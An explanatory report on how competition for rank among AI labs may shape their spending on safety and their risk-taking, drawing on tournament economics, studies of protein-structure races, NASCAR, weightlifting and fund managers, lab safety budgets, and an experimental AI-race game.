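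Stock markets sometimes react sharply to signs that a company is falling behind. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. ChatGPT had launched ten weeks earlier, and investors worried that Google was losing ground. But investors also learned something about Bard's quality from the error, so the loss was not entirely due to Google's lower rank.

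The pressure on the labs has grown as they prepare to sell shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic need to keep offering better models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars. A lab could do that from second place. The political rewards sound more like winner-take-all. Mills quotes a post in which President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

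A low-ranked lab may have to pay more to hire researchers. According to Epoch AI, Meta was trying to catch up in 2025 when it offered top researchers very large pay packages and promised its new AI division "industry-leading levels of compute". If leading labs can hire equally good people for less, the saving is part of their rank prize. But researchers may prefer a leading lab for its chips, colleagues or shares as much as for its prestige.

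None of these examples separates the value of rank from the value of a good model. A cleaner test would be to compare pairs of labs with almost identical scores and see whether the higher-ranked lab attracted more money, recruits or users.

### The prize for automating AI research first

The labs may be racing for a permanent lead over their rivals, which would be worth much more than today's sales. A lab might gain that lead if its AI could do most of the work of improving AI. Latent Space reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described GPT-6 Astra at its launch as the automated research intern he had wanted.

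Progress speeds up so much during Gan's 18-month takeoff period that half of it comes in about the last three months. When the leader finishes, a lab three months behind is only about halfway there, but it will still finish about three months later if nothing stops it. The lead is decisive only if the leader can use those months to secure something its rivals cannot win back, such as most of the customers or chips.

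In Gan's main calibration, a lab three months ahead of two level rivals has only a 38% chance of winning. Raising that chance to 90% would require a contest sensitivity about 13 times as high. The model's chance of catastrophe would still hardly rise above 81%, because doubling the sensitivity already pushes research to its limit.

Company valuations confirm that investors are looking far ahead. Peterson calculated the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify their spring 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. With a 15% discount rate and a quarter of revenue eventually left over as cash, they would need a combined $2.79 trillion in the tenth year. With a 10% discount rate and 40% left over, they would need $733 billion. In the first case, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would receive after the tenth year.

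Today's market shares are therefore little guide to most of what investors are paying for, and the valuations don't show how much more first place will eventually pay than second. An investor who expects both companies to keep businesses worth about $900 billion each would pay the same for either one as an investor who expects one to be worth $1.8 trillion and the other nothing, with equal odds for each company. Peterson also calculated what the prices would require and did not observe what investors believed.

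The first lab to automate research could create enormous value and keep only part of it, because other companies might take much of the profit. Peterson points out that the firms controlling factories or distribution may capture the profits from a new technology even when someone else invented it. If a lab's AI discovers a drug, the lab might receive only its usual fee for access to the model, while a pharmaceutical company runs the trials and sells the drug. The lab would gain more if it had negotiated royalties or a share of the business.

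Bond prices also hint at what investors expect from AI. If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. But according to MIT FutureTech, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields fell after major model releases, which suggests that bond investors were not expecting a sudden transformation. The data run only to September 2025, however, and a lab's decision to race depends on the prize it expects, which may differ from what bond investors expect.

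A modest lead in sales today could also improve a lab's chances of winning the final prize, because labs use revenue and new funding to buy chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Even a lab with little interest in this year's market therefore has a reason to compete in it.

### What scientists lose by publishing second

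Scientists also compete to be first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) measured the reward for being first among biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These biologists upload their results to a shared database shortly before publication, and the database keeps the results hidden until release. Hill and Stein could therefore identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two teams independently worked out the shape of the same protein before either knew about the other's result.

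Coming second clearly hurt, but the contest was far from winner-take-all. The second-place teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the two papers' combined total. Much of that loss came from publishing in less prestigious journals. The scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations, and this effect was about twice as large for newcomers as for veterans.

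A team's reputation mattered as well as its timing. A well-known lab that beat a lesser-known one received 65% of the citations, but a lesser-known lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%, less than the team it had beaten. If AI works similarly, an established lab that comes second would still get more credit than a newcomer that comes second.

Hill and Stein then asked 822 scientists in the field what they thought would happen to them in such a race:

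| | What scientists expected | All races | Races most like the survey question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Scientists overestimate both the chance of losing a race and the size of the loss, and multiplying the two compounds the errors. Their estimates imply an expected loss of 16% of citations, compared with about 1% in the most similar races. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not." Some of the gap between the two figures may come from scientists counting a broader range of rival papers than Hill and Stein did.

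A similar mistake by AI labs could be dangerous, because how hard they race depends on how large they think the prize is. Suppose a quarter of the industry's value depends on rank, but the labs believe half does. In Gan's model, that misjudgment alone would raise the chance of catastrophe from 49% to 75%.

Labs have better information than the biologists about some parts of the prize. They can see every day how many customers leave after a rival's release, and releases are frequent enough for them to learn from experience, while a biologist who has rarely lost a race has to rely on rumor and fear. A lab that greatly overestimated how many sales it loses by coming second would probably notice within a year or two.

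Labs can't learn about the final prize this way, because none has won or lost it before. Employees who believe that the first company to automate AI research will control the industry have no past result to test that belief against, and neither do those who disagree. Investors and recruits may also prefer a founder who promises to win everything to one who expects a comfortable second place. Labs are therefore most likely to misjudge the part of the prize that gives them the strongest reason to race.

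## Whether competing for rank draws effort away from safety

A lab that badly wants to finish first could work harder at everything, including safety. It has the most reason to cut safety work if that work competes with capability research for the same people and chips, and if outsiders reward capability more than safety. The second condition mostly holds. Customers, investors and leaderboard rankings respond to a more capable model within days, but nobody can check that quickly whether a lab has made a rare disaster less likely.

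### When only one task earns a reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs that combine tasks an employer can measure with tasks it can't. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

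In the model, a worker adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more would only match the added burden. The burden of one task can depend on how much of the other the worker is already doing, and whether the critics are right depends on this relationship.

Here is a small version with invented figures. A lab puts t₁ units of effort into capability and t₂ into safety. It earns a for each unit of capability and b for each unit of safety, where b stands for whatever the lab gains from safety without any prize, such as fewer lawsuits and a better chance of its own survival. The total cost of effort is

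(t₁² + t₂²)/2 + k·t₁·t₂

If k is positive, the tasks compete, because more of one makes the other more expensive. If k is negative, they help each other. The lab does best when t₁ + k·t₂ = a and t₂ + k·t₁ = b, which gives

t₂ = (b − k·a)/(1 − k²)

Suppose b stays at 3 while the reward for capability rises. The lab's effort on capability and safety is then:

| Reward for capability (a) | Tasks compete (k = ½) | Tasks don't interact (k = 0) | Tasks help each other (k = −½) |
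|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| 4.5 | 4 and 1 | 4.5 and 3 | 8 and 7 |
| 6 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 10 and 8 |

When the tasks compete, doubling the reward for capability ends safety work, even though the lab cares about safety as much as before. When they help each other, the same change raises safety effort from 6 to 8. Safety's share of total effort falls in every column, including the one where safety effort grows.

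Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward for the measured task should be if nobody can measure the other one:

a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of one more unit of each task. The C terms describe how quickly costs rise, and C₁₂ corresponds to k. The denominator lowers the reward if the worker dislikes risk (r) and luck affects the measurement (σ²). In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, so the best reward is B₁ − k·B₂ if the lab is indifferent to risk. Suppose a unit of capability is worth 5 to society, and a unit of safety is worth 6 to people outside the lab. The best reward for capability is then 5 if the tasks don't interact, 2 if they compete and 8 if they help each other. The case for a smaller prize therefore depends on k being positive, and it gets stronger the more safety is worth to outsiders.

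In the extreme case, it is best to offer no reward for the part of the work that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder puts no effort into these. If the builder can shift effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed draws all the effort away from care, so a fixed fee works better. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, and rare in home remodeling.

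No employer sets the prize for ranking first among AI labs, so nobody can replace it with a fixed fee. But a lab can still use another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's solutions and assign the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different jobs. A safety team with its own staff feels less pressure to chase benchmark scores. The executives who divide the chips between that team and the capability teams are still responsible for both tasks, though, so the separation protects safety only if they can't easily take the safety team's chips back.

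The effect of rewarding sales also depends on who owns the business. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to ownership, since franchisees lose money themselves if they run the business down to boost this month's sales. A lab likewise bears the loss when it damages its own reputation, but most of the loss from harm to strangers falls on others, so there it is more like a manager who earns commission on sales but doesn't own the restaurant.

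### Safety work that customers pay for

Some safety work clearly helps capability. In 2022, OpenAI trained models to follow instructions by having people rate their answers, a technique that safety researchers had helped to develop. The raters preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A lab that did this work for safety also got a much better product, so a larger prize for capability would have led it to do more of this work.

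Other safety work brings in little or no revenue. Customers don't notice when a lab spends a month checking whether a model would deceive its developers, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests may annoy them. Such work competes with capability research for chips and staff, and a thorough test can delay a release.

One lab can therefore fit both the first and last columns of the table. As the prize for rank grows, it does more of the safety work that makes models useful and less of the work that prevents rare disasters. Its total safety budget might still rise, so the total is a poor guide to whether competition is doing harm. A lab can also sincerely say that it is spending more on safety while its work on preventing rare disasters shrinks.

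### How competition affected the quality of protein structures

The best measurements of this effect come from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined whether the fear of coming second makes scientists' work worse. They used the same protein database as their study described above, which measured what scientists lost by publishing second.

Biologists usually work out a protein's shape by growing crystals of it, firing X-rays at them and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Better crystals take longer to grow but give sharper data, and the scientist decides when the fitted model is good enough. Stopping early saves time but makes the model less accurate.

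The database scores every structure on the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the model fits data held back from the fitting, and how many of its bond angles are physically implausible. Hill and Stein combined these scores into one index of quality. The database operators calculate or check the scores, so scientists cannot inflate them, and a structure can score well even if few people are interested in the protein. Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and uploading the finished structure. This measure leaves out the months spent growing crystals, so they treat their results on speed more cautiously than those on quality.

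Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein identified races as they had in the earlier study, but scientists respond to the rivals they fear, whether or not those rivals exist. They therefore also estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations its structure would probably receive, because important proteins should attract more rivals. They based these estimates on facts known beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

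Hill and Stein studied 16,215 protein structures from university and company labs, comparing proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were over 60% more likely to be in a race, though only about one in ten were. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

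Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Hill and Stein checked this and other explanations in several ways:

- **Size.** Larger proteins are harder to model. Adjusting for size explained much more of the variation in quality but shrank the effect of potential by only about 10%.
- **Careless scientists.** People who cut corners might choose famous proteins. But the same lead scientist also did worse work on important proteins than on obscure ones. The difference in speed was no longer statistically clear in this comparison.
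- **Journals.** Top journals might be less strict about technical quality. The pattern also held among papers in the same journal.
- **Scientists with less reason to race.** Publicly funded structural genomics groups set out to map as many proteins as possible, and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs.
- **Human proteins.** These attract more rivals because they matter for medicine, although they are no more complex than others. They were 3.3 percentage points likelier to be in a race. Hill and Stein estimate that this much extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

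The comparison with the genomics groups is the most convincing. Ordinary labs and genomics groups produced work of about the same quality on obscure proteins, but the ordinary labs' work was much worse on important ones. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition, which they estimate lowered the quality of important structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months, or 20%. Quality also fell somewhat with importance in the genomics groups. Either those groups also felt some pressure to be first, in which case 0.4 is too low, or important proteins are a little harder to work on.

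Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a rival was very probably doing the same work planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were almost certainly alone. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, by 3.4% on an index that covered steps such as proofreading and reviewing the literature. The drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. A survey of 8,237 researchers found that scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, would also hurry, and most would check less.

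The loss of quality was large enough to matter. About 35% of the ordinary labs' structures had X-ray data too blurred for designing drugs, by a standard Hill and Stein took from earlier research. Later teams made up about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but usually by starting from scratch, and an improved version took 3.1 years to appear on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure.

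Hill and Stein found in their earlier study that the prize for finishing first was modest. People can rush even when a contest is far from winner-take-all, particularly if they overestimate what they would lose.

This is good evidence that a race can reduce care, but some differences between the biologists and AI labs suggest a smaller effect at the labs, and others suggest a larger one. Customers can leave if they find a model unreliable, which gives labs a reason to maintain the quality that users can see. But customers can't react to hidden dangers, and a later team can't undo a catastrophe the way it can redo a protein structure. Hill and Stein also compared projects with more and fewer rivals, not contests with larger and smaller prize gaps. Frontier labs always have rivals, so we need to know how much worse their safety work gets as the prize gap widens, which the protein data don't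 show.

In the field's early days, the biologists dealt with this problem by leaving a protein alone once someone else had grown crystals of it, so that person could finish without hurrying. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins ran short. Hill and Stein do not recommend less competition overall, because competition may also attract better scientists and make them work harder.

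### What is known about the labs' safety effort

A comparable study of AI labs would need figures on how much effort they put into safety under stronger and weaker competition. The available figures are too crude even to show how large that effort is.

**Budgets.** Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for MiniMax and Z.ai:

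| Company and period | Total spending | Computing for research | Computing for customers | Staff and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |

None of these categories separates safety from capability. One percent of Anthropic's research computing in 2025 cost about $41 million, so the 5% that Gan assumes for safety would have cost roughly $205 million.

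*How much of AI labs' research is safety* used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind into safety, capabilities and other work. Contrary to what the labs' reputations would suggest, the estimated safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic between each company's first listed publication and 2025.

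The biases in this method are large and point in different directions. Labs publish little of the research that improves their best models, which inflates the safety share. If a lab published five of its ten safety projects and nine of its ninety capability projects, safety would make up 36% of its publications but only 10% of its work. If the lab then became more secretive about capability, the published share would rise even though the research had not changed. Other biases lower the share. A commenter on *How much of AI labs' research is safety* pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which could account for some of the apparent decline. DeepMind's share is lower because it publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. The author described the result as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to the real question.

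In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (March 2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A long-haul airliner carries about 200 to 400 passengers. Olson called investment in safety roles a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems.

Job titles are a weak basis for counting safety staff. An engineer who secures a lab's servers may do more for safety than someone with "safety" in their title. Headcounts also leave out computing power, which costs these companies more than staff does. As AI agents take over more of the research, a small team with plenty of chips could get more done than a large team without them.

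In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, that would work for four years on controlling AI smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that Superalignment never received close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

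The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a lab's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's total is less than 7% of next year's and less than 1% of the total in three years. OpenAI struggled to deliver even that amount. The episode is the closest thing to direct evidence that capability work crowds out safety work inside a leading lab, but it rests on a few insiders' accounts from one company. OpenAI also had years left to supply the chips when the team broke up, so nobody can know what the final share would have been.

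Testers had about six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that it took two months to discover some of its dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which is plausible. Labs also release models much more often than they did in 2023, so each one may differ less from the last. But time may still be a useful measure, because the biologists said they planned to cut their time by a third and their list of checks by only a few percent. A lab in a hurry could likewise run every test on its list but spend less time looking for problems that the list doesn't cover.

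Testing times have not fallen steadily since. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay, both in late 2026, show that the labs will sometimes hold a model back when a test finds a serious problem, but these cases don't show how long the labs spend testing when nothing has gone wrong.

### How much safety spending would be enough

An audit finding that a lab spends 3% of its budget on safety would not prove that it spends too little. Its safety researchers might have run out of useful experiments, or the lab might be growing fast and have doubled its safety work while tripling everything else. In the invented example above, the lab whose tasks help each other does a third more safety work when the prize doubles, but safety's share of its effort drops from 50% to 44%. A rule that set a minimum share would have the same problem.

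A benchmark for safety spending has to start from what more safety would be worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) started from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value saving one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

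The simple calculation gives the most that avoiding the risk could be worth, but how much to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money removes. Using a model that accounts for this, Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered, even if future generations are given no weight. The best level of spending varies widely with the assumptions. According to *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's summary of the paper, it is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half as large as in the main case, and 5.9% if spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half. It rises to 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

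One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. Anthropic's entire spending in 2025 was about 3% of that. So if Jones is approximately right, society as a whole spends far too little on reducing the risk, and the labs could not have closed the gap however they divided their 2025 budgets. But this conclusion depends on whether such sums can be spent usefully. A few hundred researchers could not suddenly put $300 billion to good use. Jones's benchmark also doesn't specify how much a particular lab should contribute.

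For a single lab, it is more useful to ask what the next dollar would achieve. At $10 million for each of 340 million American lives, a $100 million safety project is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by three in a hundred million. If a lab worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was in May 2026, counted only the loss of its own value, the project would have to lower that chance by about one in ten thousand, some 3,500 times as much. A project that falls between these two thresholds would be worth its cost to the public but not to the lab's shareholders.

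This gap comes from the hazard externality, so it would exist even if the lab had no rivals, but competition for rank widens it. If spending the same $100 million on capability would bring the lab $300 million in expected prizes, the safety project has to lower the chance of catastrophe by three in ten thousand to be worth choosing. Low safety spending is therefore consistent with rank prizes mattering a great deal or hardly at all. To tell which is true, researchers would need a comparison like Hill and Stein's, showing how the same labs' safety budgets change as the prize gap widens or narrows, but the labs don't publish those budgets.

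### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the price of a safeguard

Labs rarely reveal how much performance they give up for a particular safety measure. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, did so in October 2026 when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software as its training went on. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the result on recently discovered flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, where the model had to write a working attack within three attempts:

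| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores for DeepSeek's model and for K3. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points and a lead over DeepSeek on this test by not keeping data that a lab would have kept if it wanted the top score on everything.

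Giving up skill at attacking software was easier than it looks, because few customers choose a model for that skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also reports scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents that customers do care about. The released model scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot compared the two versions only on attacks, so its results don't show whether removing the data also weakened the model's general coding. A safeguard that lowered the Terminal-Bench score by even one point would have been much harder to accept, because the model was less than a point from first place.

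The same release included profitable safety work. On Moonshot's own stress test, the share of false claims in the model's answers fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. Customers want a model that makes fewer mistakes, so competition would have given Moonshot a reason to fix this even if no lab cared about safety.

Moonshot also had reasons besides caution to limit the model's hacking skills. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot probably removed the data before the proposal appeared, but a company that publishes its models worldwide could have anticipated such rules.

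The cut also did not make the model safe. An 81% success rate is still very high, and people who download the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that push the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and Maier reports that the company compared its model with closed ones that had been public for at least three months. This limit loosens each time a rival releases a model that is better at hacking, because Moonshot can then release a better one too without breaking its rule.

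## Whether rank prizes make contestants take more risk

A lab can become more dangerous without cutting its safety budget if it chooses riskier projects. It might rely on a training method it doesn't understand well, or release a model after a short round of tests. Rank prizes make these risks attractive because they don't depend on the margin of defeat, so a lab that already expects to lose has little to fear from a gamble that fails.

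### Why a trailing contestant gambles

Suppose Lab B expects to finish three months behind Lab A, and luck gives each lab's result a standard deviation of two months. Lab B can switch to a bolder research plan, which raises its own standard deviation to six months but sets it back by another month on average:

| Lab B's plan | Average result | Standard deviation | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
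| Cautious | 3 months behind | 2 months | 14% |
| Bold | 4 months behind | 6 months | 26% |

If customers paid for output, Lab B would reject the bold plan, because it produces less on average. But under a rank prize, the plan nearly doubles Lab B's chance of winning. Lab A has the opposite incentive, because if it adopted the bold plan while Lab B stayed cautious, Lab A's chance of winning would fall from 86% to 62%.

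If the bold plan has no other drawbacks, Lab B prefers it however small the prize gap is. The size of the gap matters once the plan also makes a catastrophe more likely. With a gap of $10 billion, the extra 12 percentage points are worth $1.2 billion to Lab B. If a catastrophe would cost it $50 billion whoever wins, it will accept up to 2.4 percentage points of extra risk, and twice that if the gap doubles.

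Many gambles, such as spending a lab's budget on an unproven design, mostly risk investors' money, but skipping a safety test may put the public at risk. Skipping tests also usually makes a lab faster on average, so the leader can be tempted to do it as well as the labs that are behind.

### When equals and leaders gamble

In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, contestants choose only how hard to work. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) also lets them choose the spread of their results. In the only equilibrium, contestants take excessive risk and make little effort, even though nobody starts out behind.

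The two-lab tournament from the start of this report helps explain why. Each lab spent $2.5 billion to make five months of progress, the prize gap was $10 billion, and each lab's luck had a standard deviation of 2.8 months. If one lab instead does no work and takes a gamble with a standard deviation of 20 months, it is five months behind on average but still wins 40% of the time. It gives up about $1 billion in expected prize money and saves $2.5 billion in costs. The other lab has the same incentive. If both take gambles of that size, luck almost entirely determines who wins, and each lab makes only about 0.7 months of progress through its own work.

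The frontier labs' enormous spending on chips doesn't look like low effort, so Hvide's equilibrium describes them poorly. A lab probably can't widen the spread of its results as much as the model allows, or can't do so without spending heavily. The model is more useful for showing that a contest can reward risk even when no contestant is ahead. Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the contestant with the most moderate result. An employer could try that, but customers and investors have no reason to pay the most to a lab in the middle of the field.

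A leader may gamble if it has many rivals. Suppose each rival's gamble succeeds a quarter of the time, and a leader that plays safe loses if any of them succeeds. By playing safe, the leader wins 75% of the time against one rival, 42% against three and 32% against four. If gambling would win 40% of the time, the leader should play safe against three rivals and gamble against four.

A risky method can also spread from a trailing lab to the leader, because the leader has a reason to copy a gamble that would turn out the same way for everyone. If a new training method will work either for both labs or for neither, the leader keeps its lead by adopting it too. Sailors do this in two-boat races, where the boat in front often turns whenever the boat behind does.

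### Racing drivers, weightlifters and fund managers

In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, Becker and Huselid (1992) tested whether bigger prize gaps lead to more accidents, using 28 stock-car races from the 1990 NASCAR season. They measured the prize gap as the average prize for the first 20 drivers minus the average for the rest. This gap averaged $11,400. To gauge reckless driving, they counted caution laps, which drivers complete at reduced speed while crews clear debris from the track.

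Overall, races with wider prize gaps did not have more caution laps. But once the gap passed about $14,200, each additional $1,000 was associated with about 4.5 more caution laps, an increase of over 10%. Below that level, each additional $1,000 was associated with about 5.5 fewer. Drivers also performed better as the gap widened, but almost all of that improvement came in races with below-average gaps. When the gap was already large, extra prize money seems to have led to more accidents with hardly any increase in speed.

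The evidence for the increase in accidents is thin. All but three of the races had prize gaps between $8,000 and $13,000, so the evidence depends on three races at most. Becker and Huselid first left out the Daytona race because its prizes were so much larger, and the effect was considerably weaker when they included it. They advised readers to interpret the result very cautiously.

Weightlifting provides better evidence because lifters announce how much risk they are taking. Each athlete gets three attempts in each of two styles and names a weight before every attempt. Only the heaviest successful lift in each style counts. Choosing a heavier weight raises the score if the lift succeeds, but also makes failure more likely. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) analysed the attempts of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world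 and European championships between 1990 and 2006. It compared each athlete's choices at different points in the same competition, so differences in ability between athletes can't explain the results.

Athletes in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kg more than when they were in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Further down the ranking they became more cautious again, probably because a medal was out of reach. Somewhere between 11th and 15th place, they attempted no more than the leaders did.

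Risk-taking rose most between the ranks where the prizes differed most, which is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that contestants respond to the size of the prize gap. In a simpler version of the estimate, athletes attempted 0.9 kg more when in sixth place than when in first. The largest increases between neighboring ranks were 0.4 kg from first to second place and 0.24 kg from third to fourth, where the medals stop.

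Genakos and Pagliero also found that leaders performed worse under pressure. An athlete in sixth place was at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight than the same athlete in first. So a leader who avoids gambles can still make mistakes because of the contest.

Fund managers have a reason to take risks because new investors favor the year's best performers. According to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), the money a fund attracts rises more and more steeply towards the top of the ranking. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, followed 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year then raised the volatility of their returns by more than funds that were ahead.

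That finding has not held up well. In 2001, the finance researcher Jeffrey Busse repeated the test with daily returns instead of monthly ones, and the difference disappeared. He attributed the original result to a bias in measuring volatility from monthly returns. Later studies have had mixed results, and in some periods the leading funds took more risk than the trailing ones. *Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* also found no sign that professional teams take more risk when they are behind. So trailing contestants don't always take more risk, even when in theory they have a reason to.

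### Safe and Unsafe moves in an experimental AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game that, unlike these contests, gives people a choice between speed and safety precautions. The researchers recruited people online, paired them and asked each to represent a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 players.

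In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advances a player by one step and an Unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe also pays more immediately. Against a Safe rival, it pays 2.4 units while Safe pays 1, and against an Unsafe rival, it pays 2 while Safe pays 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever has advanced further wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

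The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the game. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore has a 30% chance of a setback. Losers face no such risk and keep what they earned in each round.

The average earnings of players who make the same move in every round are:

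| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 against 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 against 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 against 5 |

At the two higher levels, both players do much better if they both always play Safe. But against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move gives a player a half-step lead, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round game, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the 90% group. Because the prize doesn't depend on the size of the lead, a player has a strong reason to play Unsafe once, even when doing so every round would be ruinous.

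The researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers also asked each player to choose between gambles before the game, and those choices did not predict who would play Unsafe.

After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That was significantly more than in the other groups, but recruitment may explain part of the difference, because South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In a regression that adjusts for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant.

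The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. They estimated how events earlier in the game changed the odds of an Unsafe move:

| Earlier event | Coefficient | Chance of Unsafe, if otherwise 50% | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has just played Unsafe | 0.607 | 65% | 0.002 |
| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 43% | 0.048 |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 55% | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

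The first coefficient applies when a player has just played Safe, and the second when both players have. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

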